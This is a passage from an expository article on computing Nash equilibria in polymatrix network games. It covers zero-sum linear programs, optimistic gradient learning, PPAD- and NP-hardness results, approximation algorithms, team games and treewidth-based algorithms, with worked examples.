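With 20 players and two actions each, the program has 60 unknowns and 40 inequalities, besides the constraints that make the probabilities valid.

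The argument also works for sequential games if sequence weights replace the probabilities. Each sequence then has one inequality, and each player needs one value per information set plus one for the whole game. In the poker lobby, where each of six players can have 25 sequences and 12 information sets, there are 228 unknowns and 150 inequalities, regardless of how many of the 15 possible matches take place.

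Some facts about two-player zero-sum games fail with more players, even when the total payoff is zero and the payoffs split into pairs. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, a player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. But suppose Ann can move one unit from Bob to Cal or from Cal to Bob, and her own payoff is always 0. Both choices are equilibria, but Bob loses one unit to Cal in the first and gains one from Cal in the second.

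### Learning an equilibrium by repeated play

A linear program needs the whole game in one place. Piliouras and colleagues study a method in which each player only needs to know how well their own sequences would do against their neighbours' current strategies. Ordinary *gradient ascent*, in which players shift weight towards the sequences with higher values and then move to the nearest valid strategy, can fail even in very small games.

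In *Matching Pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both choose heads with probability 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, each player changes their probability of heads each round by 0.2 times the distance of the opponent's probability from 0.5. The player who wants to match moves towards the opponent's more likely choice, and the other moves away from it. The two probabilities spiral outwards, and their squared distance from equilibrium grows by 4 per cent per round until one of them reaches 0 or 1.

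*Optimistic gradient ascent* adds a prediction that each round's values will match the previous round's. Before a round, each player takes a step from a base strategy using the predicted values and plays the result. After the round, the player updates the base strategy using the actual values. In Matching Pennies with the same step size, the squared distance soon shrinks by about 4 per cent per round.

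Piliouras and colleagues prove two results for zero-sum network games with a small enough step size. If players average their strategies over *T* rounds, the most that anyone can gain by deviating from the averages is at most a constant divided by *T*. Ten times as many rounds therefore make this bound ten times smaller. The strategies actually played also converge. After *t* rounds, their squared distance from the set of equilibria is at most

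64 · *D* · (1 + *c*)⁻ᵗ,

where *D* is the squared distance at the start and *c* is a positive number that depends on the game and the step size.

The proof combines all the players' strategies into one list and treats the network as a symmetric game between two players, each of whom chooses a complete list. This makes it possible to adapt methods from two-player zero-sum games.

The second bound falls geometrically but can still fall slowly. If *c* is 0.001, it takes about 4,200 rounds just to cancel the factor of 64. The theorem doesn't limit how small *c* can become as players are added.

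In their simulations, Piliouras and colleagues searched for the step size that gave the fastest convergence in each game:

| Game | Players | Measured convergence of |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 20 | average strategies |
| Random games with 3-by-3 matrices | 3 | current strategies |
| Random games with 3-by-3 matrices | 4 | average and current strategies |
| Kuhn poker, two matches per player | 5 | average and current strategies |

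The strategies approached equilibrium in every case, but more slowly in the larger networks. The current strategies took much longer to converge with four players than with three in the random games, and longer still in five-player Kuhn poker. In Matching Pennies, they took drastically longer with 20 players than with four, although each player still had only two opponents. The 20-player game has just 20 edges and 160 payoffs, so a long description cannot explain the slowdown.

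These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the number of players, because the games and the network shapes also differ. Piliouras and colleagues limited each poker player to two matches because convergence had been slow with more players.

### Pairwise games without the zero-sum condition

Without the zero-sum condition, finding a Nash equilibrium of a polymatrix game is *PPAD-hard*. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find.

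Its standard problem, which Rubinstein calls EndOfALine, concerns a set of points joined into lines and loops. Each point has at most one successor and one predecessor, which two small circuits compute. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. Another end must exist because a finite line with one end has a second. But with 50-bit labels there are about 10¹⁵ points, and following the line could require visiting most of them.

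A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. No such algorithm is known. The usual methods for proving NP-hardness rely on the difficulty of telling whether a solution exists, so they do not work for problems in PPAD, which always have one.

Finding an exact equilibrium is already PPAD-hard in a polymatrix game with a single edge, which is an ordinary two-player game, so this difficulty does not come from having many players. Pairwise structure makes it easy to check a proposed equilibrium by computing each player's best response, but not to find one.

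### How much error makes the problem easy

In an *ε-approximate* equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues proved that finding one is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 2√73 − 17, or about 0.088, in polymatrix games where every player has two actions and a total payoff between 0 and 1. For the same games, *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 0.191, slightly better than the previous 0.2. The difficulty is unknown for ε between 0.088 and 0.191.

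The algorithm gives every player one of three probabilities for the first of their two actions: *p*, 1/2 or 1 − *p*. All players start undecided, so their probability could be anywhere from *p* to 1 − *p*. If one action is at least as good as the other for a player, whatever probabilities the opponents could still have, the player becomes decided and chooses that action with probability 1 − *p*. This narrows the range for everyone else and may make more players decided. When nothing more changes, the undecided players choose each action with probability 1/2.

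A decided player chooses the worse action with probability *p*. Since the two actions' payoffs differ by at most 1, the player's expected loss is at most *p*.

For an undecided player, let *d* be the difference between the two actions' payoffs when all undecided opponents choose with probability 1/2. Let *s* be the most that these opponents could change the difference, up or down, if their probabilities could range from 0 to 1. Two conditions limit *d*:

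- Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so |*d*| + *s* ≤ 1.
- The player is undecided, so changes within the narrower range from *p* to 1 − *p* must be able to bring the difference to zero. This gives |*d*| ≤ (1 − 2*p*)*s*.

Together they give |*d*| ≤ (1 − 2*p*)/(2 − 2*p*). A player who chooses each action half the time loses |*d*|/2, which is at most (1 − 2*p*)/(4 − 4*p*). If *p* were 0, decided players would lose nothing, but undecided players could lose up to 0.25. The two limits are equal at *p* = (3 − √5)/4, or just under 0.191.

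The same guarantee applies to two-player Bayesian games with two actions per type, because treating each type as a player turns these games into polymatrix games.

Another way to relax the problem is to require best responses from only some of the players. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* shows how to do this in polynomial time for polymatrix games with a fixed number of actions in which at most two others affect each player's payoff. In a large game, the resulting strategies are exact best responses for at least nearly three quarters of the players.

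This approach may have limits in *generalized circuits*, networks of simple numerical and logical gates that researchers use to prove hardness results for games. According to the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, satisfying these gates approximately is PPAD-hard for some small constants, even if a fixed fraction of the gates may fail completely.

### Equilibria without randomisation

In a *pure* equilibrium, no player randomises. Unlike a Nash equilibrium in general, it may not exist. Simon and Apt proved that deciding whether a polymatrix game has one is NP-complete, even for their games in which neighbours influence which products people choose.

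The construction starts with a small network that has no pure equilibrium. Three people in a ring each choose between their home phone brand, which a friend outside the ring always uses, and the home brand of the person before them. Matching the person before them is worth more than matching the friend, so each person wants to switch if the previous person keeps their home brand, and to keep their own if the previous person switches. Keeping and switching would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three people.

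To prove hardness, Simon and Apt connect two such rings to a group of people whose different amounts of influence add up to 1. Each member buys one of two brands. In each ring, a potential buyer of one of these brands replaces an outside friend. If the members who chose that brand have more than half the influence, this person buys it too, and the ring has no pure equilibrium.

The whole network therefore has a pure equilibrium only if the group can split its influence exactly in half. This is possible for 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, since 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3 + 0.2, but not for 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split evenly is NP-complete.

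### Games between teams

Networks in which some pairs compete and others cooperate lie between zero-sum networks and arbitrary ones. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan, 2024) studies the case of two teams. Players on different teams play zero-sum games, while teammates play *coordination games*, in which both receive the same payoff. Teammates randomise independently, so they cannot act as a single player.

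Suppose Ann and Bob own cafés in the same chain and compete with Cal and Dan. Cal and Dan are *independent adversaries* if they have no effect on each other.

| Edge games | Difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Any, if all payoffs add up to zero | polynomial time |
| Two teams, one made up of independent adversaries | CLS-complete |
| Two teams in general | CLS-hard |
| Three teams | PPAD-complete |
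| Any | PPAD-hard |

The result for three teams comes from Cai and Daskalakis. CLS contains the problems in both PPAD and PLS, a class of problems solvable by making local improvements until none is left. CLS-hardness is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness, but Hollender and colleagues still consider a polynomial-time algorithm very unlikely. Their proof needs only two actions per player.

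The hardness result applies when the error must be very small and an algorithm's running time should grow polynomially with the number of digits of accuracy. For moderate errors, Hollender and colleagues give a simple gradient-descent algorithm for games with independent adversaries. Its running time grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this factor by 100, and ten-digit accuracy would make it 10²⁰. Anagnostides and colleagues later settled the case of a team facing a single adversary, which the 2024 proof did not cover.

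### Treewidth

Some algorithms exploit the shape of the network instead of the payoffs. They divide the players into small overlapping groups, called *bags*, and arrange the bags in a tree. Any two players joined by an edge must share a bag, and the bags containing any given player must be connected in the tree. The *treewidth* of a network is one less than the size of the largest bag, in the arrangement that makes the largest bag as small as possible. A tree with at least one edge, such as a chain, has treewidth 1, a ring has treewidth 2, and a complete graph of *n* players has treewidth *n* − 1.

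Suppose 20 players in a chain have two actions each, and we want the combination with the highest total payoff from the edge games. The bags are the 19 pairs of neighbours. Starting at one end, we record the best total so far for each action of the player shared with the next bag. We check 19 × 4 = 76 combinations of actions instead of 2^20 = 1,048,576. In general, the work per bag grows exponentially with the size of the bag. Kearns and colleagues used a related method to find approximate Nash equilibria in graphical games on trees.

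*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* uses treewidth for a different problem, in which a mediator recommends actions and groups of players may deviate together. The algorithm looks for recommendations that minimise the largest average gain any permitted group can obtain. Its running time grows exponentially with the treewidth, and the paper proves that this exponential growth is unavoidable under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

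The algorithm's network joins two players whenever they both affect the same payoff, so it can have many more edges than the network of pairwise games. The section on one-shot games described a wholesaler and 19 market stalls. If their payoffs split into pairs, the polymatrix game has 19 edges and 152 payoffs, and its network has treewidth 1. But all 20 players affect the wholesaler's total payoff, so the algorithm's network joins every pair of players. Its treewidth is 19, and one bag has 1,048,576 combinations of actions.

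The algorithm fixes this by adding a pair of one-action players for each edge. These *edge players* receive the two payoffs from the edge game, and the original players receive 0. When a group deviates, its members' edge players count as part of the group, so its total gain is the same as before. The average is still taken over the original players only.

Each payoff now depends on only two players who have a choice. A bag can consist of the wholesaler, one stall and one edge player, which gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 combinations. The treewidth falls from 19 to 2, and the 38 bags have 152 combinations in total.

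Edge players cannot help when the original network has a large treewidth. In the game with 20 friends and two messaging apps, every pair interacts, so the treewidth is 19 with or without edge players. The paper's experiments with larger polymatrix games use random networks, and in two of the three series of tests, players have one neighbour on average.
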